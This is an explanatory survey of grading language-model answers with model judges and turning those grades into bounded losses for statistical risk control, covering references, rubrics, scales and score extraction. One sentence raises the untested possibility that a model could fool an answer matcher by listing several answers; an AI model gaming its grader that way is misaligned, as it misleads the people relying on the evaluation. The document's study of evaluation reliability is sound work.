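# Grading free-form answers with a language model and turning the grades into bounded losses

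## Free-form answers, judges, losses and risk

People grade a language model's free-form answers well but slowly, so developers now often give the job to a second language model, called a judge. Statisticians have developed methods called risk control, which tune a system so that its average loss provably stays below a chosen limit. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, and these methods need it to have a known minimum and maximum, normally 0 and 1. A judge's grade can be converted into such a loss, but the guarantee then applies to the answers as the judge graded them, and judges make mistakes.

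Suppose a user asks a model why the Earth has seasons. The test's author has written a reference answer, an answer accepted as correct that the judge sees for comparison: "The tilt of the Earth's axis gives each hemisphere more direct sunlight and longer days for part of the year." The model replies, "Our planet leans as it goes round the Sun, so the north and the south take turns at getting stronger light." The judge gives this reply a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 because it has the cause right but leaves out the longer days. That 7 is the raw score, s, the judge's number before any conversion. Dividing s by 10 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a loss, ℓ, of 0.3.

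### Why comparing strings fails

A teacher would see at once that the two sentences about the seasons largely agree, but a program that compares words would miss this because the sentences share only "the" and "and".

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe grading as deciding whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct answers. If the set has only one member, a string comparison is enough. For most questions of interest, however, the set contains too many paraphrases to list.

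Research on question answering long relied on two measures, which Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) define and criticize in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to one of the references and 0 if not. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. One of their questions asks what, apart from many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain" and a system answered "rain". The fractions are 1 and 1/2, so F1 is 0.67, even though the answer omits the crucial word "infrequent". "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0.0 against the reference "50–140 cm", which is the same range, while "P is not equal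 to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

Such cases are common. Bulian and colleagues showed human raters thousands of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. None of the answers exactly matched a reference, but the raters accepted 55% of them as at least as good as the reference. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that exact match also fails on reordered words and differences in the level of detail. It notes that BERTScore, a later measure that compares texts by their representations inside a neural network, may still mark down a correct answer for being long.

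Token F1 lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − F1 can serve as a bounded loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses token F1 in one of its worked examples. But Bulian and colleagues found roughly the same proportion of acceptable answers at every F1 level above zero, so an answer scoring 0.6 was about as likely to be acceptable as one scoring 0.3. A guarantee on this loss would therefore be valid but would give little information about correctness.

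In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how far off rule-based grading can be. They ran 36 models on 15 tasks, asked each to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, and used rules to grade the text after that phrase. On tasks where the answer comes from a given passage, the rule was ROUGE-L, another word-overlap measure. It understated accuracy by 12 to 31 percentage points across the thirteen Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in their main comparison. The Gemma models followed the format almost perfectly and still lost up to 31 points, often because their answers were wordier than the reference. On multiple-choice tasks, rule-based grading moved Qwen-3 32B down 18 places in the rankings. The "true" accuracies came from another language model, which is a little circular. But human evaluators agreed with that model's labels 97.5% of the time over 3,212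 annotations, and an error rate of that order could hardly produce gaps this large.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by allowing only one correct answer. They also change the task from producing an answer to choosing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without ever seeing the question. It chose correctly 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%.

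### Model judges since 2023

Two works of 2023 made the use of model judges common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 multi-turn questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra and had GPT-4, a leading model of the time, grade chatbots' answers. Most of the questions had no reference answer, and they considered word-overlap measures useless for these. They tried pairwise grading, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, and pointwise grading, in which it scores one answer on its own. In some cases they also gave the judge a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. The other work, G-Eval, applied model grading to generated text more generally, and its approach is still used. In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang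 and colleagues (2025) describe their judge as being in the G-Eval style. It scores answers using a rubric, or written list of criteria, that covers correctness, faithfulness, completeness and clarity.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call language-model judges the dominant way of evaluating language models. They point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry, where judges grade the output of working products as well as benchmark answers. They also warn that raw agreement rates, such as 80%, make a judge look better than it is, because two graders will agree fairly often by chance.

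### From a grade to a guarantee

Getting from an answer to a statistical guarantee takes four steps: grading the answer, converting the grade to a loss, choosing a threshold and establishing the guarantee. In the seasons example, the first two steps gave a grade of s = 7 and a loss of ℓ = 0.3.

Whoever converts grades into losses has to decide how bad each mistake is. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which software reads brain scans. A mistake on a stroke has a loss of 100, and a mistake on a normal scan has a loss of 0.1. Dividing both losses by 100 would put them on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their proportions.

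Choosing a threshold requires two more concepts, risk and the calibration set. Risk is the expected loss over the inputs a system will receive. If the model's answers to all the questions its users will ever send would average a loss of 0.22, its risk is 0.22. Developers can't observe that average directly, so they estimate it from a calibration set, which consists of held-out examples with known losses or labels. Here it might be 500 past questions, each with the model's answer and the judge's grade.

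Suppose the system computes a confidence score for each answer, for instance how often it gives the same answer when asked again, and releases the answer only if the score reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise it declines to answer, and the loss for that question is 0. Raising λ withholds more answers, so the average loss can only fall or stay the same. The developer sets a target risk, α, of 0.10. At the lowest λ, the system releases every answer and the 500 calibration losses average 0.22. At λ = 0.6 they average 0.095, which leaves a small margin below the target for sampling error. If no lower threshold leaves such a margin, the developer picks 0.6.

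In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen in roughly this way keeps the expected loss on a new example at or below α. Bates and colleagues prove a different version of the guarantee, which accounts for the chance of an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the chosen setting is at most α. If δ is 0.05, there is at most a one in twenty chance that calibration yields a threshold whose risk exceeds α.

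Neither theorem guarantees anything about a single answer. With a target of 0.10, the system may well return the reply about the seasons, which has a loss of 0.3, as long as enough other losses are smaller. In this set-up the average also includes questions the system declined, so the answers users see can have an average loss above 0.10.

All of this depends on the calibration questions resembling the future ones. The usual form of that assumption is exchangeability, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, shuffling the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card affects what remains. Exchangeability is useful because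 it lets us treat the next example like any of the calibration examples. If 99 calibration losses and one future loss are exchangeable and no two are equal, the future one has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of being the worst. If a developer calibrates on schoolchildren's questions about astronomy and then opens the system to lawyers, the assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Pang and colleagues built a working system along these lines. Their judge scores an answer from 0 to 100, and they convert the score J into a severity of 1 − J/100. The system uses a calibrated threshold to decide whether to release an answer or take another action, such as generating a new one. Their theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most α. That loss also involves a separate check on the answer's quality, which the system needs only during calibration.

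In the seasons example, the judged loss, computed from the judge's grade, is 0.3. It can differ from the human loss, which is the loss that human graders would have assigned. A science teacher who considered the longer days a minor point might have given the reply 9 out of 10, for a human loss of 0.1. Calibrating on judged losses gives a guarantee about judged losses, which may not hold for human losses.

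### Why the loss needs a known range

Suppose one system never has a loss above 1, and its risk is 0.1. A second system behaves the same way, except that one answer in a million causes a loss of a million. This rare loss adds 1 to the average, so the second system's risk is about 1.1, eleven times that of the first.

A developer who tests the second system on 1,000 questions has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the disaster. Otherwise, the data look just like data from the first system. A method that guarantees a valid upper bound on the risk of any system must therefore give a bound of at least 1.1 with probability close to its confidence level, even when the system being tested is the harmless one. The loss of a million was an arbitrary choice. With a loss of a billion at the same odds, the bound would have to reach 1,000, and larger losses would raise it without limit.

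Bahadur and Savage turned this into a theorem in 1956. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove it with the same argument. Mixing a tiny probability of an enormous value into any distribution can move the mean anywhere while hardly changing a sample of size n. Bates and colleagues state the version for losses, which are usually nonnegative but may be unbounded. Suppose a rule computes an upper bound on the mean from a finite sample, and the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of nonnegative losses with a finite mean. Then the rule must return infinity with probability at least 1 − δ.

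A known maximum removes the difficulty. If no loss can exceed 1, an event with a probability of one in a million adds at most one millionth to the risk, whether or not it turns up in the sample. The simplest result of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, it says that, except with probability δ, the true risk is no more than the sample average plus

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

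With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, this margin is about 0.034. It is proportional to the range, so it would be 3.4 for the brain-scan losses on their original scale, which goes up to 100. Conformal risk control uses the maximum more directly. It in effect counts the unseen next loss as the worst one possible, so no threshold could qualify if the loss had no maximum. With 500 calibration examples and a maximum of 1, counting the next loss this way adds about 0.002 to the estimated risk.

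Other assumptions can replace a range. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) assumes a known upper limit on the variance or a similar measure of spread, and Bates and colleagues treat losses whose standard deviation is at most a known multiple of their mean. But something about the losses must be known in advance. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) finds that the classical bounds it reviews, including Hoeffding's and Bernstein's, all require more than nonnegative losses. The bell-curve approximation needs no stated maximum, but it is reliable only for large samples. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, its bounds fell below the true mean far too often when large losses were rare but not negligible.

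Most developers could only guess at a limit on the variance of an unknown loss. The range of a judge's grades is known, because the scale has two ends and software can reject any grade outside them. However, all answers at or beyond the lower end of the scale get the same grade. An answer that blames the seasons on the Earth's distance from the Sun and one that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine might both score 0 and receive a loss of 1. A developer who wants the fatal dose to count for more has to give the error about the seasons a loss well below 1, much as the brain-scan example does with strokes and normal scans.

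## Grading an answer against a reference

A program fills a template with the question, the candidate answer and anything else needed for grading, sends it to a language model acting as the judge, and searches the text of the reply for a grade. The contents of the template can matter more than the choice of model.

### Inside one grading call

Pang and colleagues publish their full grading prompt. They tell the model to be "a meticulous grader for short QA responses", to score each answer from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, and to mark wrong facts down sharply. They then list four weighted criteria, three example grades, the required output format, and finally the question, the references and the answer. Their main judge is a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and they limit its reply to 200 tokens (words or word fragments).

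The criteria are correctness (weight 0.60), faithfulness (0.20), completeness (0.15) and clarity (0.05). Correctness means factual accuracy and agreement with the references, faithfulness means that the answer neither invents things nor contradicts the references, and completeness means that it covers the essential points. Suppose the judge gives an answer 90, 100, 60 and 100 on these. The total is

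0.60 × 90 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 54 + 20 + 9 + 5 = 88,

so s = 88 and the loss is 0.12. The poor mark for completeness costs only 6 points, and even a 0 would cost only 15.

Pang and colleagues take reference answers from a question-answering dataset, have a model paraphrase each one six or ten times with instructions to keep the exact meaning, and give the judge the paraphrases. This gives the judge more phrasings to recognize, but it doesn't add a second correct answer, and any mistake in the original carries over into every paraphrase. The prompt includes an instruction to use general knowledge if a question has no references, so the same template can switch to a quite different kind of grading without any change in the output.

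The judge sees only the "head" of the answer, which is the first sentence or the text after "Final:", cut to at most 16 tokens. This is meant to keep a long, fluent explanation from distracting the judge from a wrong fact. It suits a question like "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?", from the example grades, but would work poorly for the question about the seasons. If every word and comma is one token, the judge would see "Our planet leans as it goes round the Sun, so the north and the south" and nothing about stronger light. The judge would also miss any false statement after the head, so a guarantee based on these grades covers only the heads of answers.

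Pang and colleagues added the example grades to make the judge use the full scale. They describe the three examples as low, middle and high, but the scores are 15, 95 and 90, so the judge has no mid-scale example to compare a half-right answer with.

The judge has to reply in JSON with a total and four sub-scores. The sample reply in the prompt has a total of 88.6 and sub-scores of 56.0, 17.6, 11.0 and 4.0. The sub-scores add up to the total, so they are already weighted, and the 56 is out of a possible 60. The written instructions don't specify this, so for the answer above, a judge might return either the weighted scores (54, 20, 9 and 5) or the unweighted ones (90, 100, 60 and 100). A program written for unweighted scores would apply the weights a second time to weighted ones and get 38 instead of 88. Comparing the judge's total with one computed from the sub-scores would catch the error.

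Other prompts ask for a simpler output format. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a pairwise prompt in which the judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict in square brackets (A, B, or C for a tie), so the program only has to find the brackets to extract the verdict.

Some replies will contain no usable grade. The judge may refuse to discuss a question about poisons, run out of tokens before closing the JSON, or return an out-of-range score such as 880. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, dropped one small model, Gemma 2 2B, as a judge because it was too inconsistent in following the output format. With a better judge, the program can ask again, but it still needs a rule for replies that remain unreadable. Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies are unreadable and the other losses average 0.10. Dropping the 30 leaves the average at 0.10, while counting each as a loss of 1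 raises it to 0.127. Dropping them is harmless only if the ungraded answers resemble the graded ones, and refusals probably cluster on sensitive subjects. The effect can be small. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) counted abstentions and failed calls against one of its findings, no figure fell by more than 1.9 points.

A few control answers can test the whole grading call. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its judges the case, a reference solution and a model's essay. For each case, it also submits three controls in place of the essay: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. Unless the reference solution scores near the top and the other two controls score near the bottom, there is little reason to trust the essay grades.

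### Right or wrong against a short answer

In the simplest form of grading, the judge sees a question, a short reference and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching and propose it as a replacement for multiple choice. A developer can convert an existing multiple-choice question by hiding the options from the model being tested and using the correct option as the reference.

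They first tested matching on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems whose answers software can check by rule. They measured agreement with the rule-based grades using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice grading reached 0.26. They then had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

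Matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then go back over the choices, and the extra text costs more than running the matcher. The test was also harder without the options, with scores on GPQA-Diamond falling by more than 20%.

The method needs questions with one correct answer, apart from paraphrases. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for this reason, and those that remained leaned towards science and engineering. Matching an answer to a reference can also be harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking for a cycle is easy, but deciding whether two graphs are the same can be very hard. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by listing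 several answers in case one matches.

Benchmark builders already grade this way. Chandak and colleagues mention Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. The newer *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests the memory of AI agents and uses Qwen3-32B to mark answers right or wrong. Its builders had at least two people label each of 300 answers, and Qwen3-32B's marks were right 92.67% of the time.

A grader can use a short reference to catch a wrong name or date, but not to check details the reference doesn't mention, so an answer with the right name and an invented biography may well pass. Graders can also make mistakes when an answer is more or less detailed than the reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of Korean legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Its mistakes included accepting generic answers that left out a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defense, and rejecting correct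 answers for being more specific than a terse official reference.

### Partial credit and expert checklists

Graded scoring lets the judge distinguish an incomplete answer from a wrong one, but judges and people disagree most often about the intermediate scores. *AuthTrace* (2026), which tests how systems gather evidence from one author's writings, scores answers from 0 to 3. On 200 answers, its main judge's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with a human annotator's, and most of the disagreements were over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. The judge and the annotator agreed 82% of the time on whether the answer was correct. A single score also doesn't show whether an answer lost points for an omission or a false statement.

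A checklist scores each fault separately. Experts write down what a good answer must contain or avoid, the judge rules on each item, and a program adds up the points. For the seasons question, the tilt of the axis might be worth 5 points, stronger light 2 and longer days 3. The reply that leaves out the longer days then gets 7, and the item scores show where it lost the other 3. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that health evaluations now use expert-written criteria in this way.

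On one well-defined item, a judge can agree with people nearly as often as they agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six annotators decided whether responses contained a particular violation from a written rubric. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 among the annotators.

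Deciding how many marks to deduct for a fault is harder than spotting it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a Thai bar-exam answer reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited the decisive provision, Section 1023/1. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models identified the missing citation in their explanations but still put the answer in the tier for a correct result with acceptable reasoning. Their scores are close to the human average of 5.3, a mark that none of the examiners gave. A checklist could set the deduction for the omission in advance, if the examiners could agree on it.

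Checklists also miss whatever their writers didn't think of. A reply about the seasons could earn all 10 points and still claim that it is safe to look directly at the winter sun. A panel of judges may still misgrade a confusing item. *GPBam* uses the median of three judges from different developers, which protects against one harsh or lenient judge but not against a mistake that they share. Shared mistakes seem to be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 errors that a grading model called Jev Noul had made on HealthBench, a health benchmark graded by rubric. Three language-model judges repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent.

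### Grading with no reference

Many tasks, such as writing a travel blog, have no single correct answer, so the judge gets only the request and the answer. The *TrustJudge* prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, with no weights. Without a reference, a judge can grade tone and clarity, and it can catch errors that are visible in the answer itself or that contradict its own knowledge.

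For factual questions this last condition is a serious limit. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) describe two ways a judge can fail. It may lack information about a recent event or an obscure person, or it may have the information and still produce a confident false verdict. Neither failure is visible in the verdict, so they let the judge search the web or abstain. Errors also tend to be lenient. When Chandak and colleagues examined two strong judges without references, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as correct. These are the dangerous errors for risk control, because they record losses of 1 as 0.

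*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* finds that numerical scores change when the same judge grades the same answer again, cluster near the top of the scale, and often tie.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that can't be detected from the reply alone. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reasonable-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them quoted $100 to $300 per square foot.

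Giving a judge the source document improved its accuracy much more than switching to a more expensive judge. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, using claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

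### How much a reference helps

Krumdick and colleagues probably ran the most careful test of references. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. A response counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, so the results describe fairly clear cases.

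Every judge agreed with the experts more closely when it had a human-written reference. Qwen 2.5 7B with such references could do better than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, without them. Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from a different question. That is no real difference, so the benefit doesn't come from just having more text in the prompt. κ rose to 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified, and to 0.69 with human-written references.

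*RAVEL* (2026) finds a still larger effect on writing tasks. It measured how often its judge gave the higher score to the text that people preferred in a pair. When the task was to write a whole text, the judge agreed with people on 92% of pairs. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Despite these results, Kumar and colleagues show that adding a reference to the grading prompt can make grading worse. They asked a judge to find errors in news summaries and in short factual answers, and varied whether it was given the source material, a correct reference, both or neither. The scores are balanced accuracies.

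| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source material | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article undid most of the benefit of giving it the article. The judge still found the errors, but it flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. Kumar and colleagues think it compared each sentence with the reference, which is short and easy to check, instead of searching the article. Two good summaries of the same story can include different facts, so a true sentence can look unsupported because the reference leaves it out. This result comes from one judge and one collection of news stories, although two repeat runs of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same scores.

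*RAVEL* doesn't really contradict this, because a sample of good writing helps a judge decide which of two texts is better, even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is true. For short answers, the reference worked better than the source material, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference.

### Wrong references and references written by models

Reference answers can contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

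A judge that writes its own references has a related problem, because they are least reliable on the questions where they are most needed. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its κ for choosing the correct response from a pair fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers as references. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly finds that having the judge answer the question first made it better at catching wrong answers when its own answer was right, but worse at grading when its own answer was wrong.

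Human editing seems to matter less when the model's references are mostly sound. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), people corrected references that GPT-4o had written for deliberately tricky comparisons, and GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. For a developer with a limited budget, this suggests spending experts' time on questions the model is likely to get wrong.

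The effect of a wrong reference is less obvious. The judge might follow it and reject correct answers, or ignore it and rely on what it learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues found signs of the former when they edited their references to be wrong but kept the style. κ dropped to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when the judge had no reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took factual questions and swapped the reference for a different name or term, for example replacing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with a man who never played football. They then wrote one answer to match the original reference and another to match the substitute. The judge had to grade by the reference in the prompt, even when it was wrong. On a set of science questions, random substitutes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what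 a judge would score by rejecting every answer. The judges did worst when the answer and the reference both named the substitute, often marking the answer incorrect.

When Lee and colleagues chose a substitute that the judge believed to be the right answer, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges weren't simply bad at following instructions. The drop was larger for famous names and for facts that never change, and smaller for facts that change quickly. This may explain why wrong references misled the judges in the finance experiment, since a judge is likely to have firm beliefs about elementary science but much weaker ones about the accounting treatment of a particular lease.

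Firmer instructions helped a little, cutting GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Newer models did better. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test, and a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost 13.8, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Lee and colleagues' figures suggest that the problem is shrinking, although they stress that larger models were no safer, which is true of the Qwen models they compared by size.

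A judge can disregard the reference even in ordinary use, where nobody has tampered with the references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 grades by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which the dataset's author meant to ask who played the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model replied that the two children in the story have no names. The judge disregarded the reference and marked this as correct, which is arguably the fairer verdict on the question as written.

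## Scales and how a single score is obtained

A judge can grade the same answer differently depending on the scale in the prompt and on how a program turns the model's output into one number. The reply about the seasons got 7 out of 10, which is a loss of 0.3. If the same judge gave it 4 out of 5, the loss would be 0.2, and if it gave 65 out of 100, the loss would be 0.35.

### The effect of the scale

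In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models grade 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Some tasks were fairly objective, such as rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, and others were open-ended, such as grading summaries or chatbot answers. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the results don't depend on how many grades each scale allowed.

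Li and colleagues compared the students' average grade for each item with the models' average grade. One of their two measures is the normalized mean absolute error:

nMAE = (1/R) × (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here mᵢ and hᵢ are the models' and the students' average grades for item i, n is the number of items, and R is the length of the scale. If the loss is 1 − s/R, the nMAE is also the average gap between the judged loss and the human loss.

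The other measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is designed for numerical grades, whereas κ is mostly for categories such as right and wrong. It compares the variation between items with the variation that comes from the graders. For k graders and n items,

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)),

where MS_I, MS_R and MS_E measure the variation between items, the variation between graders, and what is left over. Suppose people give five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1 even though the judge is always a point too low. The three quantities are 5, 2.5 and 0, so the ICC is 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83. On a 0–5 scale the nMAE is 0.2.

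| Scale | ICC between people and models | nMAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Agreement with the students was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, but it depended more on the choice of judge. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 with the students, and a small Mistral model had 0.60. GPT-4o's ICC differed by only 0.06 between its best and worst scales. The best scale also varied by benchmark: 0–100 for sentence similarity, 0–10 for the chatbot answers of MT-Bench, and 0–5 for the other four. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so a few odd grades could change the order of the scales. Li and colleagues also reran two of the judges at four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token). The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight runs, and 0–10 came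 last in five.

MT-Bench had the lowest nMAE of any benchmark on the 0–10 scale, 0.078, but an ICC of only 0.57. When most answers deserve similar grades, a judge's grades can be close to human grades on average even if the judge is poor at telling better answers from worse ones. Such a judge may be good enough for estimating an average loss, but not for deciding which answers to withhold.

Li and colleagues then rescaled all the models' grades to run from 0 to 1 and compared each judge with itself across the three scales, using the full benchmarks. If the scale made no difference, the ICC would be close to 1. It averaged about 0.95 for judging toxicity but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the Mistral model's was only 0.48. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement would probably appear even if a judge used the same scale twice. Either way, a developer who sets a threshold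 using 0–10 grades can't safely switch to 0–100 and divide by ten, and needs to recalibrate for the new grades.

No scale seems to be best in general. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was best for at least one combination. Using a sample of human-graded answers to choose the scale and the way of reading the score worked better on new answers than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

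### Ways to read a score

When a language model reaches the grade in its reply, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. *TrustJudge* points out that keeping only the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution.

Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. For the second, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Greedy decoding returns 4 both times. The alternative is a probability-weighted mean,

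s = Σ y · p(y),

where y runs over the allowed scores and p(y) is the probability of each, rescaled so that they add up to 1. This gives 4.4 for the first answer and 3.6 for the second. If a score of 5 means a loss of 0 and a score of 1 means a loss of 1, the losses are 0.15 and 0.35, where greedy decoding would give 0.25 for both.

G-Eval used weighted means in 2023. Liu and colleagues found that weighted means tracked human grades better than the most likely scores did in most of their runs. They also trained a model to combine the grades of six judges. Its rank correlation with human grades was 0.26 with only the most likely scores as input, 0.31 with only the weighted means, and 0.37 with both.

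The same approach can turn a yes-or-no verdict into a score between 0 and 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and divides the sum by the total probability of the yes and no tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, "YES" 0.1 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

Weighted means require token probabilities, which some providers don't offer or offer only in part. One commercial service described in *Auditing the Judge* returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a scale from 1 to 5 but not for all 101 grades from 0 to 100. A grade such as 85 may also take two tokens in some models. If a judge explains itself before grading, the explanation may largely determine the grade, so the probabilities don't show what grade the judge would have given after a different explanation.

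Calling the judge several times and averaging the grades captures this variation, and it needs only the text of each reply. The temperature has to be above zero, because otherwise the replies will be nearly identical. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a single odd grade, but it can also hide a real error that only some of the calls detect. If five calls return 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1, and the two low grades reflect such an error, the median is still 9, while the mean is 5.8. The spread of the grades can also provide a range of plausible scores instead of a single one.

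### Bunched grades and favorite numbers

Judges use far fewer grades than the prompt allows. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three recent models grade 15,406 responses with greedy decoding. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible grades, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the grades were multiples of five.

Even these counts overstate how finely a model grades, because it may use some grades thousands of times and others once. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated the chance that two random responses get the same grade. For one judge it was 0.143, which is what it would be if the judge used 7 grades equally often (1/0.143 ≈ 7). By this measure and a related one, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used grades and a 1–5 scale to 3 to 4. The longer scale was two or three times as fine, although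 it has about twenty times as many grades. Pang and colleagues' scale allows 1,001 grades because it includes one decimal place, but it probably yields far fewer distinct ones.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* reports an extreme case from the Thai bar exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 could award half marks, but all 15 of its cross-graded scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was in converting them into scores.

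Bunching is more serious when a judge avoids one end of the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers a judge that is given a scale from 1 to 5 but returns only 3, 4 or 5. Under the conversion above, the loss cannot exceed 0.5, however bad the answer. The loss still has a known range, so risk control would run without warning.

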